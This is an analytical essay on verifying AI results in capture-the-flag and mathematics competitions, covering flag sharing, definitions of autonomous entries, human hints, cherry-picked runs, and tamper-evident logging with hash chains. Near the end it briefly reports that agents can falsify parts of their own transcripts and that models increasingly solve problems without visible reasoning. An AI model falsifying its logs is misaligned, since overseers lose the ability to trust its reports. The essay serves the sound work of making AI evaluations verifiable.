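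In *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, Burket, Chapman and colleagues (2015) measured flag sharing at PicoCTF 2014, a 12-day competition. They generated ten of its 66 tasks from templates, made 100 versions of each, and assigned the versions at random to 3,185 eligible teams. For each version of one task, a program added a new flag to a message and encrypted the message by shifting every letter a random number of places through the alphabet. Every team could use the same method, but most pairs of teams needed different flags.

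Teams made 127,412 submissions to these ten tasks, and 1,081 of them were flags from another version. These flags came from 460 teams (14%), none of which won prize money. Burket and colleagues put the rate at about 0.8% of submissions, but this makes sharing look rarer than it was because most submissions were wrong. Counting each team once per task leaves 530 cases, compared with 16,604 correct solves, or about one for every 31 solves.

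In 68% of the cases, the team later solved the task itself. If every team had had the same flag, the other 170 or so cases would have counted as false solves, raising the total by about 1%. The effect on a single task could be much larger. On the cryptography task Repeated XOR, 182 teams found their own flag, while 56 tried someone else's, and only a quarter of those 56 ever solved the task. If all teams had shared one flag, the scoreboard would have shown 224 solves, 42 of them false. Most of the copied flags came from Stack Overflow, a programming forum where a student had asked for help and other users had posted the answer.

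A match with another team's flag does not always mean cheating. Some PicoCTF students played in class, formed a new team after school and reused flags they had found themselves. The method also misses some sharing, because two teams had a 1 in 100 chance of getting the same version of a task.

Generated versions can also differ in difficulty. One of the 100 versions of another PicoCTF task had an encryption key of zero, which left the message unencrypted, so the teams that received it could read the flag. This hardly affected a contest with thousands of teams, but an AI system that attempts each task once might get that version. Organizers can look for such flaws by comparing solve rates across versions.

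Newer figures come from smaller or messier settings. Vykopal and colleagues gave personalized tasks to a class of 207 students and found seven suspicious cases, three of which involved one student submitting another's answer. Only one of those three looked much like answer sharing. In another, the students said they had shared a laptop, and in the third, the answer was "asd", which people often type as a test.

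*Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (2020) describes an earlier course with clearer evidence. Twice, a student submitted the flag for a task that was still locked for them. Three students eventually confessed to using their classmates' flags.

The organizers of BYUCTF 2026 had to ban 65 teams before they had ten clean ones for the leaderboard. That figure includes teams that broke the event's rule against using AI, and the organizers give no breakdown, so it can't be compared with PicoCTF's.

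Organizers can also set a trap. At TAMUctf 2024, they used a fake account to send a flag to a player who was asking for help. According to the team's statement (InfoSecIITR, 2024), a teammate submitted the flag five minutes after the player posted it in the team's chat, despite a warning from other members. The organizers disqualified the whole team. This method catches people willing to use a flag they were given, but it can't show how many others are sharing flags.

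### What per-team flags miss

If Team A sends Team B its solving script instead of its flag, Team B can run the script on its own copy of the task and get a flag that is correct for Team B, so the server doesn't detect the cheating. Coldwind expects cheaters to switch to this as soon as they discover that flags differ between teams, and suggests that this is one reason organizers seldom use per-team flags.

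In the third case from Vykopal and colleagues' course, a student probably switched from copying an answer to asking how to get it. The student submitted a classmate's answer, which the server rejected, and submitted the correct one about five and a half minutes later. Vykopal and colleagues think the student had asked for the command that produced it.

Timing can sometimes reveal that a competitor got the method from someone else. Vykopal and colleagues worked out that nobody could complete one task in less than 45 seconds, even without stopping to think, and became suspicious of three students who took 58 seconds. This check is much less useful for AI agents, because they can read a task and run the right command almost at once.

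If a task varies more deeply from team to team, a script borrowed from another team can fail. Burket and colleagues found such tasks easier to write for beginners than for experts, because beginners are practising known attacks, while expert tasks often depend on a single surprise that is hard to reproduce in many forms. Even when a borrowed script fails, teams can still share the idea behind the solution. LakeCTF's organizers concede in *The no-LLM policy* that a determined team can get around the rules on flag sharing and outside help.

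### AI entries that share

One person can run many AI agents at once, so sharing flags between accounts takes almost no effort. Suppose two agents each solve half the tasks, and whether one solves a task is independent of whether the other does. If they pool their flags, both accounts will show 75% of the tasks solved. A reader would see two strong agents whose results seem to confirm each other, but both scores come from one combined system that the operator entered twice.

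Whether an operator's agents are cheating when they share flags depends on how the operator enters them. If each player is allowed only one team, running two accounts already breaks the rules. If organizers let one operator enter several agents separately, the extra accounts are legitimate, but passing flags between them would normally still be cheating. The same agents could work together openly as one team. Claw-Stack's *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* (2026) reports that a team of coordinated agents solved 40 of 44 tasks at BearcatCTF 2026 and came 20th of 362. That result is evidence of how the agents perform as a group, not individually.

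Shared memory is harder to judge. Two agents that use the same notes on hacking techniques, written before the event, are like two people who took the same course. But if one agent adds the solution to a live task and the other reads it, they have shared a solution, even if each then extracts its own flag. Per-team flags would not reveal this. Organizers could ask entrants to declare which accounts have the same operator or a shared memory that agents can write to during the event, and then count accounts with a shared memory as one entry.

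### What five received flags could do

The AI vs. Humans results show that a few shared flags could move a team many places up the ranking. Two agents solved 14 of the 20 tasks and came 65th and 66th, while teams with 19 solves took places 20 to 33.

If the agent in 65th place had received five flags from another team, it would have had 19 solves and a success rate of 95% instead of 70%. It would have finished somewhere between 20th and 34th, depending on how early the flags arrived, because speed broke ties. That would have moved it from the top 16% of registered teams to at least the top 9%, and perhaps the top 5%, without solving anything more. Each flag would have raised it six to nine places on average.

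Nothing suggests that any entrant shared flags between agents. Palisade could have done so most easily because it ran two agents, but one solved 19 tasks and the other solved 14. Sharing flags would have closed that gap, so the gap is some evidence that Palisade kept the agents separate.

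## What counts as an autonomous entry

Human help can give an agent credit for solves it did not earn, just as a shared flag can. Organizers who want to prevent this have to decide which human actions matter, because the word "autonomous" doesn't make that clear.

An entry is autonomous if people start and watch the run but make no solving decisions. A solving decision is a choice about how to tackle a task or what to answer, such as suggesting a method, typing a command or throwing out a wrong answer. Human intervention is any act by a person during the run that could change which answers the system submits. An entry can still be autonomous after an intervention that involves no solving decision. For example, if a power cut stops an agent and its owner restarts it, the restart is an intervention because the agent would otherwise have submitted nothing more, but the owner has not decided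 anything about how to solve the task.

Both definitions depend on when the run starts. AI Village's *HalCTF* announced a contest for AI agents at DEF CON 34, the 2026 edition of a large hacking conference. According to AI Village's *HalCTF Player Preview*, teams can watch a running agent and stop it early, but cannot send it messages or commands. They can launch it as often as they like, so a team can watch its agent fail, rewrite the prompt and launch it again. People may therefore steer an agent over ten launches without intervening during any of them. For a claim about what an AI did at an event, the run should start when anyone on the team can first see the tasks and end with the last submission.

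### Automation, speed and preparation

Mayoral-Vilches, one of CAI's developers, borrows a distinction from robotics in a 2025 paper on the gap between automation and autonomy. An automated system carries out steps someone set in advance, like a factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times. An autonomous system adapts to situations its designers did not plan for. A script that tries every password from 1300 to 2000 is automated because, although nobody touches it while it runs, a person has already worked out how to solve the task. So a run without human intervention is not enough to show that an AI solved the task.

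Mayoral-Vilches also proposes six levels of autonomy for security tools, modelled on those for self-driving cars. The levels depend on how much of the work a tool can do alone, from planning an attack to repairing the weakness. He places CAI around Level 4 and says that no system has reached Level 5. Because these levels describe only a tool's abilities, a contest result still needs a description of what happened in that run. The owner of a Level 4 tool could leave it alone for a whole contest or guide it through every task.

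He also argues that whenever a person can veto the AI, that person is part of the decision. His example is XBOW, an AI system for finding security flaws. Its makers called it fully autonomous, but their security team reviewed its reports before submitting them to HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of flaws. In a contest, such a review would be a solving decision, because it filters out wrong answers. An off switch that nobody uses also gives a person power over the run, but it can't have changed the score.

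An entry's speed is a poor guide to whether it was autonomous. At AI vs. Humans, the best human teams kept pace with the agents, and players told Petrov and Volkov that, after years of competing, they recognized the standard techniques. Autonomous systems can also be slow. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a team of agents that proved 4,257 mathematical statements used in checking software. Aria ran for about 16 days and needed a person only to start it.

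An autonomous entry can also depend on a great deal of human work done beforehand, such as the 500 hours that went into CAI's harness. CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* (2025), the rules of a contest for AI agents, lets entrants write prompts, combine several agents and tailor them to a category of tasks. It forbids hints about a particular task and solutions written into the code, so entrants can supply only knowledge that would also help with unseen tasks. A live contest mostly prevents task-specific hints, because nobody can write one for a task they haven't seen. CSAW needed a written ban because its contest used 50 existing tasks.

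### The three CSAW levels

CSAW, short for Cyber Security Awareness Week, is a student-run event that has hosted contests for hacking with language models since 2023. Its organizers sort entries by who controls the work. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, define three levels:

| | Human in the loop | Hybrid | Autonomous framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the next step | The person and the model together | The person and the agent, with explicit hand-offs | The agent |
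| Who runs the tools | The person | Mostly the agent; the person steps in when it gets stuck | The agent |
| Who may edit prompts during solving | The person | The person, when stepping in | Nobody |

At the autonomous level, people may start, stop or monitor the agent. In the 2025 standard track, teams could choose a different level for each task. This is sensible because a team may let its agent work alone on an easy task and help it with a hard one.

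The standard track had 16 tasks, and 22 teams made valid submissions. The organizers screened these using logs of the work. The 17 human-in-the-loop teams solved an average of 2.7 tasks, the two autonomous teams 5.5, and the three hybrid teams 7.7. The paper's task-by-task counts imply an average of 3.2 for the human-in-the-loop teams, which leaves the order unchanged. If these averages are taken at face value, a hybrid entry presented as autonomous would show about two more solved tasks than an autonomous one.

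That estimate comes from comparing only five teams, which chose their own levels. The teams that relied on people most did worst, so more human involvement did not always go with a higher score. Xi and colleagues caution that the groups may have differed in experience and engineering effort. The levels are useful for describing who did what, but we can't tell from these results how much human help affected the scores.

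The hybrid level is also very broad, covering everything from an agent that got one nudge in two days to one that a skilled hacker steered throughout.

### What other events allow

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a contest for school students, added an AI Models Track in 2026. Under the track's rules, people may only start the run, watch the model's output, and restart backend services if an API (the connection between software and a model) fails. During the six-hour window, they may not solve tasks by hand or fix, edit or improve the answers.

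CSAW's definition is clearer about prompts, because it rules out editing them during solving. IOAI's list of forbidden acts concerns answers, so rewriting a prompt during the competition window would violate only its general statement that people may just start the run. IOAI is clearer about restarts, because its exception for API failures doesn't cover restarting an agent that has given up or is repeating itself. IOAI also requires entrants to declare their tools and any prompts and scaffolding that people wrote, so this preparation is allowed but must be disclosed.

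Hack The Box calls the AI teams in its AI vs. Humans event autonomous, and Petrov and Volkov call them "fully autonomous", but neither account gives a rule on human intervention or describes a check for it. The developer of imperturbable told the organizers that he had "iteratively tweaked" his prompts for the two categories of task, but did not say whether he stopped when the contest began. The scores are a sound record of what the entrants achieved, but the claim that the outside entrants achieved it autonomously depends on their own word.

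Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* (2026) describes teams in Neurogrid, the November 2025 contest for AI teams, as "AI-augmented" and working "with human-in-the-loop oversight". This seems to conflict with 0ca's report of competing "without any manual intervention". But 0ca's own writeup includes a phase headed "Human-in-the-Loop", in which 0ca solved five tasks by working interactively with a model in Cursor, an AI code editor.

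Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark in May 2026 had a "Hybrid Mode" that let players use AI to summarize logs, write scripts or suggest hypotheses. The company excluded fully autonomous and semi-autonomous solves, as well as models running unattended. At this event, 54 teams held accounts for AI agents. If those teams followed the rules, a person led every solve and none of the accounts was an autonomous entry.

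Events that restrict AI define autonomy differently from events that test it. UMass CTF's *UMassCTF 2026* bans agents from one division if they return a flag with "no meaningful human involvement". A player who gave an agent one good hint could argue that the ban didn't apply. The same hint would break the olympiad's rule because the entry would no longer be autonomous enough.

### Hard cases

It helps to ask how much solving information a person adds, meaning information about a particular task that makes its answer easier to find. As a rough test, an action adds none if someone who had seen neither the task nor the agent's output could have done the same thing.

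| Act | Solving information the person adds |
|---|---|
| Restarting after a crash | None if the crash is the only reason; a little if the person also thinks the agent was on the wrong track |
| Pausing at a chosen moment | None from the pause itself |
| Choosing which task to attempt | A little: which tasks look solvable, but not how to solve them |
| Editing a prompt between tasks | Anything from none to the whole solution |
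| Picking one of several candidate answers | A lot, if the person can recognize the right one and the agent can't |
| Repairing the harness mid-event | Usually little about any one task |
| Passing a login check | None, unless getting past the login is part of the task |
| One model supervising another | None, if no person chooses when or how it steps in |

A person can raise an agent's score without giving it any information about how to solve the task. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task and each restart gives it an independent attempt, three attempts raise its chance to about 66%, even if the person restarting it doesn't understand the task. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* found less experienced players in a live CTF doing something similar. They kept prompting the AI, hoping for a better answer, which the paper calls "answer shopping". Restarts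 after a crash should therefore resume the interrupted attempt where possible, and entrants should report any extra attempts.

Whether an ordinary restart should count against a system also depends on the claim being tested. A restart counts against the claim that a system can work unattended for two weeks. But a failed internet connection is barely relevant to whether the system can break a cipher, and scoring the task as a failure would measure the connection rather than the system's ability.

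A pause usually leaves the agent less time, so by itself it is more likely to lower the score than raise it. The problem is that people might use the pause to read the trace, look at the unsolved tasks and write a better prompt. Waiting can also help if the organizers release hints in the meantime. An entrant should log why the pause began and what changed before it ended.

Choosing tasks is a skill that some agents have. Hack The Box describes a test in which an agent looked at point values, categories and submission statistics and tried to start with the easy tasks. If a person chooses instead, the agent benefits from that person's judgment, though it still has to find the solutions. This help matters little if the agent has time to try everything, but it matters more when time or money is short, because a good choice keeps the agent from spending either one on tasks it can't solve. An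 entrant can avoid the problem by fixing the order in advance or running every task.

Prompt edits are harder to judge, because the same sentence can be ordinary preparation or a hint. HalCTF supplies a basic agent whose standard prompt includes the tip that an error message for a website folder may mean the folder contains a specific file. AI Village added such tips after watching the agent attempt real tasks. The tip is general hacking knowledge when it is written before the event. But if a team watches its agent give up on such a folder during the event, then adds the tip and relaunches the agent, it has told the agent where to look. The distinction depends on what the person had seen when writing the tip, so a reviewer needs the time of the edit as well as its text.

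Having a person pick among a model's answers matters much more in mathematics than in hacking. Suppose a model writes five proofs, only one of which is correct. If it submits one at random, it succeeds 20% of the time. If a mathematician who can spot the correct proof chooses which one to submit, the model succeeds every time, even though the mathematician wrote none of the proof. In a capture-the-flag contest, unless the organizers limit wrong guesses, the agent can submit all five candidate flags and the server will accept the correct one, so nobody needs to choose.

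OpenAI described human help in its entry for First Proof's first round. For some problems, it presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". Its staff also sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented on them. OpenAI called this "limited human supervision" and acknowledged that a properly controlled evaluation would have needed a cleaner process. Choosing an attempt and suggesting a strategy are both part of solving a problem, even when they take few words, so the affected proofs were joint work.

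Repairing a harness may reveal nothing about a solution and still change the score a great deal. If Palisade's staff had repaired their harness during Cyber Apocalypse so that it could interact with external machines, their entry could have attempted about 40 more of the 62 tasks without receiving a hint about any of them. The score after the repair would have been a better measure of the model but a worse record of what the original entry could do alone, so it would be useful to have the scores from both before and after the repair.

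A person who types a password for the contest website adds nothing to the solution. Organizers can make even this help unnecessary by giving agents their own access, as at Neurogrid, where agents could start the task servers and submit flags through a software interface. But if getting past a login page is part of the task, a person who does it has solved part of the task.

An entry can be autonomous even if another model supervises it. In First Proof's second round, the most successful system, from ETH Zurich, solved six of the ten problems. Nature reports that an "advisory council" of the three major chatbots vetted or improved ChatGPT's answers, which is the same work that OpenAI's staff did in the first round. The result should be credited to the whole system rather than to ChatGPT alone, but the supervision involved no human help. Similarly, CAI's software estimates how uncertain the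 main model is, partly from the probabilities the model gave to its own output, and can hand a few steps to a second model when the estimate crosses a threshold. If a person watched the same estimate and decided when to switch, that would be an intervention.

### An ambiguous account of CAI

CAI's contests show how hard it can be to apply these definitions to a published result. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, of the company Alias Robotics, present CAI's high placings in five contests as victories by autonomous agents. But they also write that CAI can get through whole contests "in an automated manner", with "humans teleoperating" it through its human-in-the-loop features. In robotics, teleoperating a machine means controlling it from a distance, and a machine controlled that way is not autonomous.

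The sentence may describe only what the software allows, meaning that a person can take over CAI but did not need to during the contests. The paper gives this reading some support by crediting a "minimal-intervention architecture" that doesn't require "extensive human guidance". But minimal intervention could still include a brief hint that decided the result.

The other reading is that people stepped in when CAI got stuck. This is plausible because Mayoral-Vilches, in a separate paper on autonomy, calls CAI "semi-autonomous" in practice, as complex situations still require strategic insight from a person. He published that paper in June 2025, before three of the five contests, so CAI may have needed less help by the end of the year.

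Pauses add to the uncertainty about how autonomous an entry was. At Pointer Overflow, CAI worked for a total of 24 hours, in several blocks spread over 60 hours. At an industrial security contest run by the company Dragos, its operators paused it after about ten hours and stopped it for good after 24. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues present such pauses as a handicap, which is correct if nobody intervened during them. The paper doesn't give the reason for each pause or list what the operators changed or typed.

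CAI's results are therefore best treated as hybrid in CSAW's sense. They are good evidence of what CAI and its operators achieved together, but they can't support the paper's stronger claim that autonomous agents now dominate such contests, although that claim may be true. With a short list of what people did at each event, readers could have judged whether CAI's entry was autonomous or hybrid.

### Declare, log and score separately

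Under a workable rule, organizers declare in advance which acts people may perform during the run, and entrants log anything else they do. The organizers separately score the tasks affected by those other acts.

The declared list of human actions can be limited to starting the run, watching it, logging in, and restarting it after specific failures. It should also define when the run begins, so that nobody can treat every relaunch as a new run. For any other action, the log needs to record the time, the tasks concerned, what the person had seen, and the exact text or code that changed. A note such as "gave the agent some encouragement" is too vague, because it could describe "keep going", which adds no information about the solution, or "try the login form again, with a quotation mark in the username", which may give the solution away.

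*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), a mathematics paper written with an AI agent, is an example of such a record, since it lets readers distinguish the agent's work from the researchers' decisions. In the stage that produced the theorems, the agent received a prompt and no further human input until it delivered its answer. In a later stage, the researchers decided to look for an explicit counterexample, which the autonomous runs had not produced. The agent found one in its first turn, and the researchers then asked for smaller ones.

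Scoring autonomous and human-assisted work separately is more informative than penalising human help, because a penalty hides the help in the total score. Imperial College London ran the *IN-CYPHER Hackathon*, a contest for AI agents, in Singapore in September 2026. According to the event page, no human intervention is allowed, but according to the schedule, intervention "is penalised". Under CSAW's 2025 rules for agents, a final solution that doesn't come from the AI loses 10% of the task's score. Read literally, this rule would give ten solutions found by people the same score as nine found by an agent, if all tasks are worth the same.

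Some acts affect more than one task. After a harness repair, every later solve belongs in the separate score unless the entrant can show that the old harness would also have solved the task. This may be too harsh on a team that fixes a trivial bug in the first hour, so organizers could let teams restart the whole run within a short grace period. The rule also favors dishonest entrants, because all the solves of an entrant who logs nothing count as autonomous. But with a written list, entrants at least can't claim they thought "autonomous" meant something else.

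0ca's writeup gives enough detail to apply the rule. It sorts 30 solved tasks into five phases. In the first two, 0ca's agent BoxPwnr solved 18 tasks with no reported hints. In the third, five tasks were solved in the interactive sessions in Cursor. In the last two, Claude Code and Codex solved seven, and 0ca encouraged them to try new approaches when they gave up. 0ca switched models between phases, which gave unsolved tasks more attempts but no information about their solutions. Based on this account, the first 18 tasks count as autonomous, the five from Cursor do not, and the status of the other seven depends on exactly what 0ca typed.

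## Evidence supplied by the entrant: assurances, logs and code

Readers have only 0ca's own account of what 0ca typed at Neurogrid. Most published results are similar, in that the organizers check the answer but the entrant supplies the evidence of how the system reached it. That evidence may be an assurance in a press release, a log of the run, or the code itself.

### Marking proofs and watching the exam room

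The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, verifies both its human contestants' answers and the process that produced them. On each of two days, students have four and a half hours to solve three problems, and they must write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

The IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) provide for both answer verification and process verification. For answer verification, the leaders of a student's team and the host's markers, called coordinators, assess the student's proofs independently of each other, then meet to settle the score using a marking scheme approved by a jury of all the team leaders. Process verification happens in the exam room, where students must work independently and may bring pens, rulers and compasses but no books or computers. A Chief Invigilator reports to the jury on the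 conduct of the exams.

Coordinators can mark an AI company's proofs too, but nobody from the IMO sits in the company's offices to see who is helping.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points, enough for gold. Official graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI arranged its own grading. According to Dawn, Google quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as confirming its 35 points. But *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, by the mathematician Emily Riehl in Scientific American, also quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO could not validate the methods behind the AI results, including how much computing power was used, whether people were involved, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. His confirmation therefore covered Google's answers but not how Google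 got them.

Some markers objected even to the word "official". One of them wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that employees of an AI company had brought laptops to a dinner after the closing ceremony and asked graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The marker thought it misleading to call a result "officially graded" just because a couple of individual graders had looked at it. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* makes the same complaint, and adds that no formal rules governed AI participation that year. In the normal procedure, coordinators also compare notes so that similar gaps in different proofs lose the same number of points.

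This dispute matters less because Google and OpenAI published their proofs, which any competent mathematician can check. A commenter on the coordinator's post went through three of the problems and expected full marks on each. The startup Harmonic published proofs of five problems in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Graders have little left to mark once someone has confirmed that the Lean version states the right problem. But Lean's check doesn't show whether a model found the proof alone or a mathematician supplied the main idea.

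A hint that gives away the main idea of a proof can be very short. According to another comment on the coordinator's post, people who got Google's public model Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve some of the problems had added "Let's proceed by induction" after the first problem and a suggestion to use analytic geometry after the second. A third reader would have called it cheating if the number 6 appeared anywhere in the prompt for Problem 4. A marker can't detect such hints in a finished proof, so someone would have to read the prompts. As far as the commenters knew, neither company had posted them.

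Google disclosed some of its preparation in an announcement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. It gave Gemini a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and "some general hints and tips" on approaching olympiad problems. If Google wrote the tips before it saw the competition problems, they are ordinary preparation, like the work on CAI's harness. To be sure, outsiders would need to see the tips and know when they were written.

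They would also need to know about unsuccessful attempts. The IMO publishes students' marks even when they are zero, as the coordinator points out, whereas a company that does badly can keep quiet. Riehl notes that AI systems often generate several solutions and submit the one they judge strongest, which she compares to several students working separately and handing in only their best answer. Even if a model makes the choice, a proof picked from two attempts and one picked from 2,000 are evidence of quite different abilities.

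### Perfect scores in 2026

A year later, the arrangements were stricter. According to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an AFP news agency report published by GMA News, companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company known in English as RedNote, both reported perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. Xiaohongshu said that it sent its solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading, and that "any form of human intervention was strictly prohibited" during the test.

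A deadline is an improvement on laptops at a dinner because it limits how long people have to help and how many attempts they can make. The size of that improvement depends on the deadline's length, which AFP doesn't give. The statement about human intervention is weaker evidence because it describes a rule, not a check that the rule was followed. The IMO also forbids students to use computers, but it still has invigilators to check that they comply.

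The IMO appears not to have published its 2026 rules for AI entries or explained what it checked. Its general regulations limit participation to invited teams of school students, so an AI system isn't formally a contestant. That summer, the headlines on the IMO (2026) news page covered the ceremonies, the Fields Medals and OpenAI's offer of ChatGPT Pro subscriptions to gold medalists, but not the AI scores. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), by contrast, published the *Rules & Format* for its AI track before the event. The public evidence that nobody helped the AI achieve the mathematics result is Xiaohongshu's own statement.

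A Chinese news report, *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金 创新解法惊艳全场* (2026), describes the result as an official IMO gold certification. It argues that the test shows the model's true ability because experts write the problems in strict secrecy, so a model can't train on them in advance. Secrecy is a reasonable ground for ruling out advance training, but it doesn't establish the model's true ability, because a person could still have supplied a hint. The secrecy also ends when the students finish. By the time the companies received the problems, hundreds of teenagers were free to discuss them online, so an entrant would also have to show that its model couldn't search the web.

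None of this is a good reason to doubt that AI could solve these problems in July 2026. Deedy Das, an investor, wrote on LinkedIn that he had given the problems to four leading models and that all four scored 42, although AFP doesn't report who marked the answers. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that Xiaohongshu promised to release its model openly, which would let outsiders test it too.

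In 2025, by contrast, Google and OpenAI used unreleased models, so nobody else could try to reproduce their scores. Riehl reports that when MathArena, a site that tests models on contest problems, gave that year's problems to five models already on the market, none produced a completely correct solution. Evidence about the process matters most when outsiders cannot repeat a result, and in that case only the entrant can supply it.

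Organizers may be reluctant to demand more evidence, such as logs, from companies they hope will sponsor them. According to *IC 2025 Jul Minutes* (2025) from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, committee members heard that sponsorship talks had led to invitations for AI companies to compete on site. One member warned of the "immense backlash" at the IMO, where a main concern was the lack of transparency.

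### What CSAW entrants hand in

CSAW, the student-run event that classes entries as human-led, hybrid or autonomous, requires teams to submit evidence rather than just an assurance. According to Xi and colleagues, each team had its own online repository for this evidence. A team that worked with a model by hand had to submit the complete conversation. An autonomous team had to submit untampered traces of the agent's run, along with all its code and data. A hybrid team had to submit both kinds of record, detailed enough to show where control passed between the person and the agent.

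Reviewers then read the material to check whether the flag followed from the recorded steps. A correct flag with no explanation earned no points. The rule had to be strict because the organizers distributed the standard track's tasks in a database that also contained the correct flags. A flag alone therefore proved almost nothing, and reviewers also had to rule out copying.

One of the rejected submissions was missing only the last step, decrypting the flag. The task, obligatory-rsa, involved two keys for RSA, an encryption system whose security depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into two primes. The two keys shared a prime, which made them easy to break. For example, 77 and 91 have 7 as their greatest common divisor, and dividing by 7 gives the other primes, 11 and 13. The submitted script did the equivalent with the real keys and checked the result correctly. But its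 last line printed a flag that was already typed into the code, instead of using the broken keys to decrypt it. The team may well have decrypted the flag earlier and pasted it in, but the reviewers couldn't tell, so they rejected the submission.

In another case, a team submitted a run on a task called "lost pyramid" as autonomous, but the log included a prompt from a person that named the two weaknesses to exploit and gave technical details for one of them. The agent then extracted a secret and used it as the prompt suggested. The reviewers rejected this run too, because they could not separate what the agent had discovered from what the person had told it. The rule is meant to catch this kind of help, but the reviewers caught it because the team had left the hint in the log.

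Xi and colleagues count eight invalid submissions, two in 2024 and six in 2025. In 2025, 42 teams across three tracks made valid submissions. The count includes only the problems that reviewers could see. Teams had some reason to hide others, because the 2025 scoring offered a bonus of up to 25% for autonomous or customized systems with detailed traces.

The organizers also tried to estimate how much of the thinking people had done by having GPT-5.2 classify 48 conversation logs from teams that worked with a model by hand. It labeled 29 as led by the model, with people mostly asking for the next step or the whole solution, and only one as led by the person. So an entry with a "human in the loop" may involve very little human problem-solving.

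Two people checked 15 of the labels and agreed with 12. With so few checked, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. The disagreements were between neighboring categories, which matters because disputes about autonomy are often about whether an agent got a small hint or none. These teams had also openly declared that they were working with the model, so the exercise did not test the harder problem of finding human help that a team has tried to hide.

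### Two autonomous teams

In CSAW's 2025 standard track, 75 teams registered, 38 took part, and 22 solved at least one task with a valid submission. Only two of the 22 were autonomous. They solved five and six of the 16 tasks, an average of 5.5, compared with 2.7 for the human-led teams and 7.7 for the three hybrid teams, though the best human-led team solved eight.

Two results can't support a general estimate. If we treat the two teams as a random sample from a large population of similar entrants, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average number of tasks solved runs from below zero to almost 12. The interval is this wide because two scores contain hardly any information about how much such teams vary. These two happened to be one task apart, but a third team might have solved none or 12. The teams were also not a random sample, because they chose their own level of autonomy.

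The averages also leave out the 16 teams that took part without a valid solve. Some of these may have done almost nothing, because posting a message on the event's chat server counted as taking part. But if two of them had run autonomous agents, including them would cut the autonomous average from 5.5 to 2.75, about the same as the published figure for the human-led teams. That figure also leaves out teams without a valid solve, so we can't tell how the comparison would look with everyone included. Xi and colleagues plan to have the same teams work both with and without human help, which would be a much better test.

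### Does a coherent trace show autonomy?

Even if a trace contains every step from reading the task to submitting the flag, and every step appears to come from the agent, a person may still have helped, because the entrant decides which record to hand over and what goes into it. The trace is still some evidence of autonomy, since a person who removes a hint from a log has to lie deliberately, while one who merely describes a run as "autonomous" may just be using the word loosely.

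An entrant can mislead readers with an unaltered log by choosing which run to submit. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task, and its owner runs it 20 times. The chance that at least one run succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the owner submits only a successful trace, the agent appears to have solved the task at the first attempt. Readers need a list of all the runs to correct that impression, because they can't learn about the other runs from a single trace.

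A trace is also a poor guide to where an idea came from. It records the text that reached the model, but a person's suggestion can be part of ordinary input, such as a file of notes or revised instructions. Reviewers spotted the hint in "lost pyramid" because it arrived as a prompt in the middle of a run. If it had been in a file of background notes, they might have mistaken it for preparation.

An acceptable trace is therefore stronger evidence against careless cheating than against skilled cheating. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A reader initially thinks an entry is as likely to have been autonomous as not, and expects 95% of honest autonomous entries to produce an acceptable trace. If the reader's worry is a careless team that copies flags, perhaps 10% of such teams could also produce one. An acceptable trace then raises the probability of autonomy from 50% to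 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If the worry is instead a skilled team that quietly helps its agent, perhaps 80% of such teams could produce one, and the probability rises only to about 54%.

Strict reading can also penalize honest entrants. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Such an agent might go straight to the right answer, which a reviewer using CSAW's rule might mistake for a copied flag. Hacking competitions can partly solve this by asking for a record of actions and outputs instead of reasoning. An agent that breaks into a server has to send commands, and the server has to reply, however little reasoning the agent writes down. A mathematical proof requires no such interaction, so a model could produce one with almost nothing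 in the trace before it.

Researchers found in 2026 that agents can falsify parts of their own transcripts, so an entrant may unknowingly submit an inaccurate log.

### Records that are harder to change

Organizers could require entrants to stream their logs live. The harness would send each message, command and output to the organizers as it happened, so the entrant could no longer edit the log afterwards or choose which of the streamed runs to submit. Organizers would also see long pauses and could ask about them at the time. But an entrant could run a second copy of the agent without streaming it, and use what that copy learned in the streamed run. Live logs would also reveal a team's methods during the contest if anyone leaked them.

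Time-stamped hashes avoid that risk. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file, however small, gives a completely different string. At regular intervals, the entrant publishes a hash of the newest part of the log combined with the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, mₙ)

Here mₙ is the newest part of the log, H is the hash function and hₙ is the string to publish. Nobody can read the log from the hashes, so the team's methods stay private until the entrant releases the log after the event. Anyone can then recompute the whole series. If the entrant has altered an early entry, no later hash will match the published one.

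A published hash proves that the log existed in that form when the hash was published, but not that the log was accurate or that it was the only one. An entrant could publish hashes for 20 runs under different names and release one log. Organizers could reduce this problem by making entrants register each run before it starts and release every registered log, including those of failed runs. Entrants could still make unregistered runs, but they would be breaking a clear rule.

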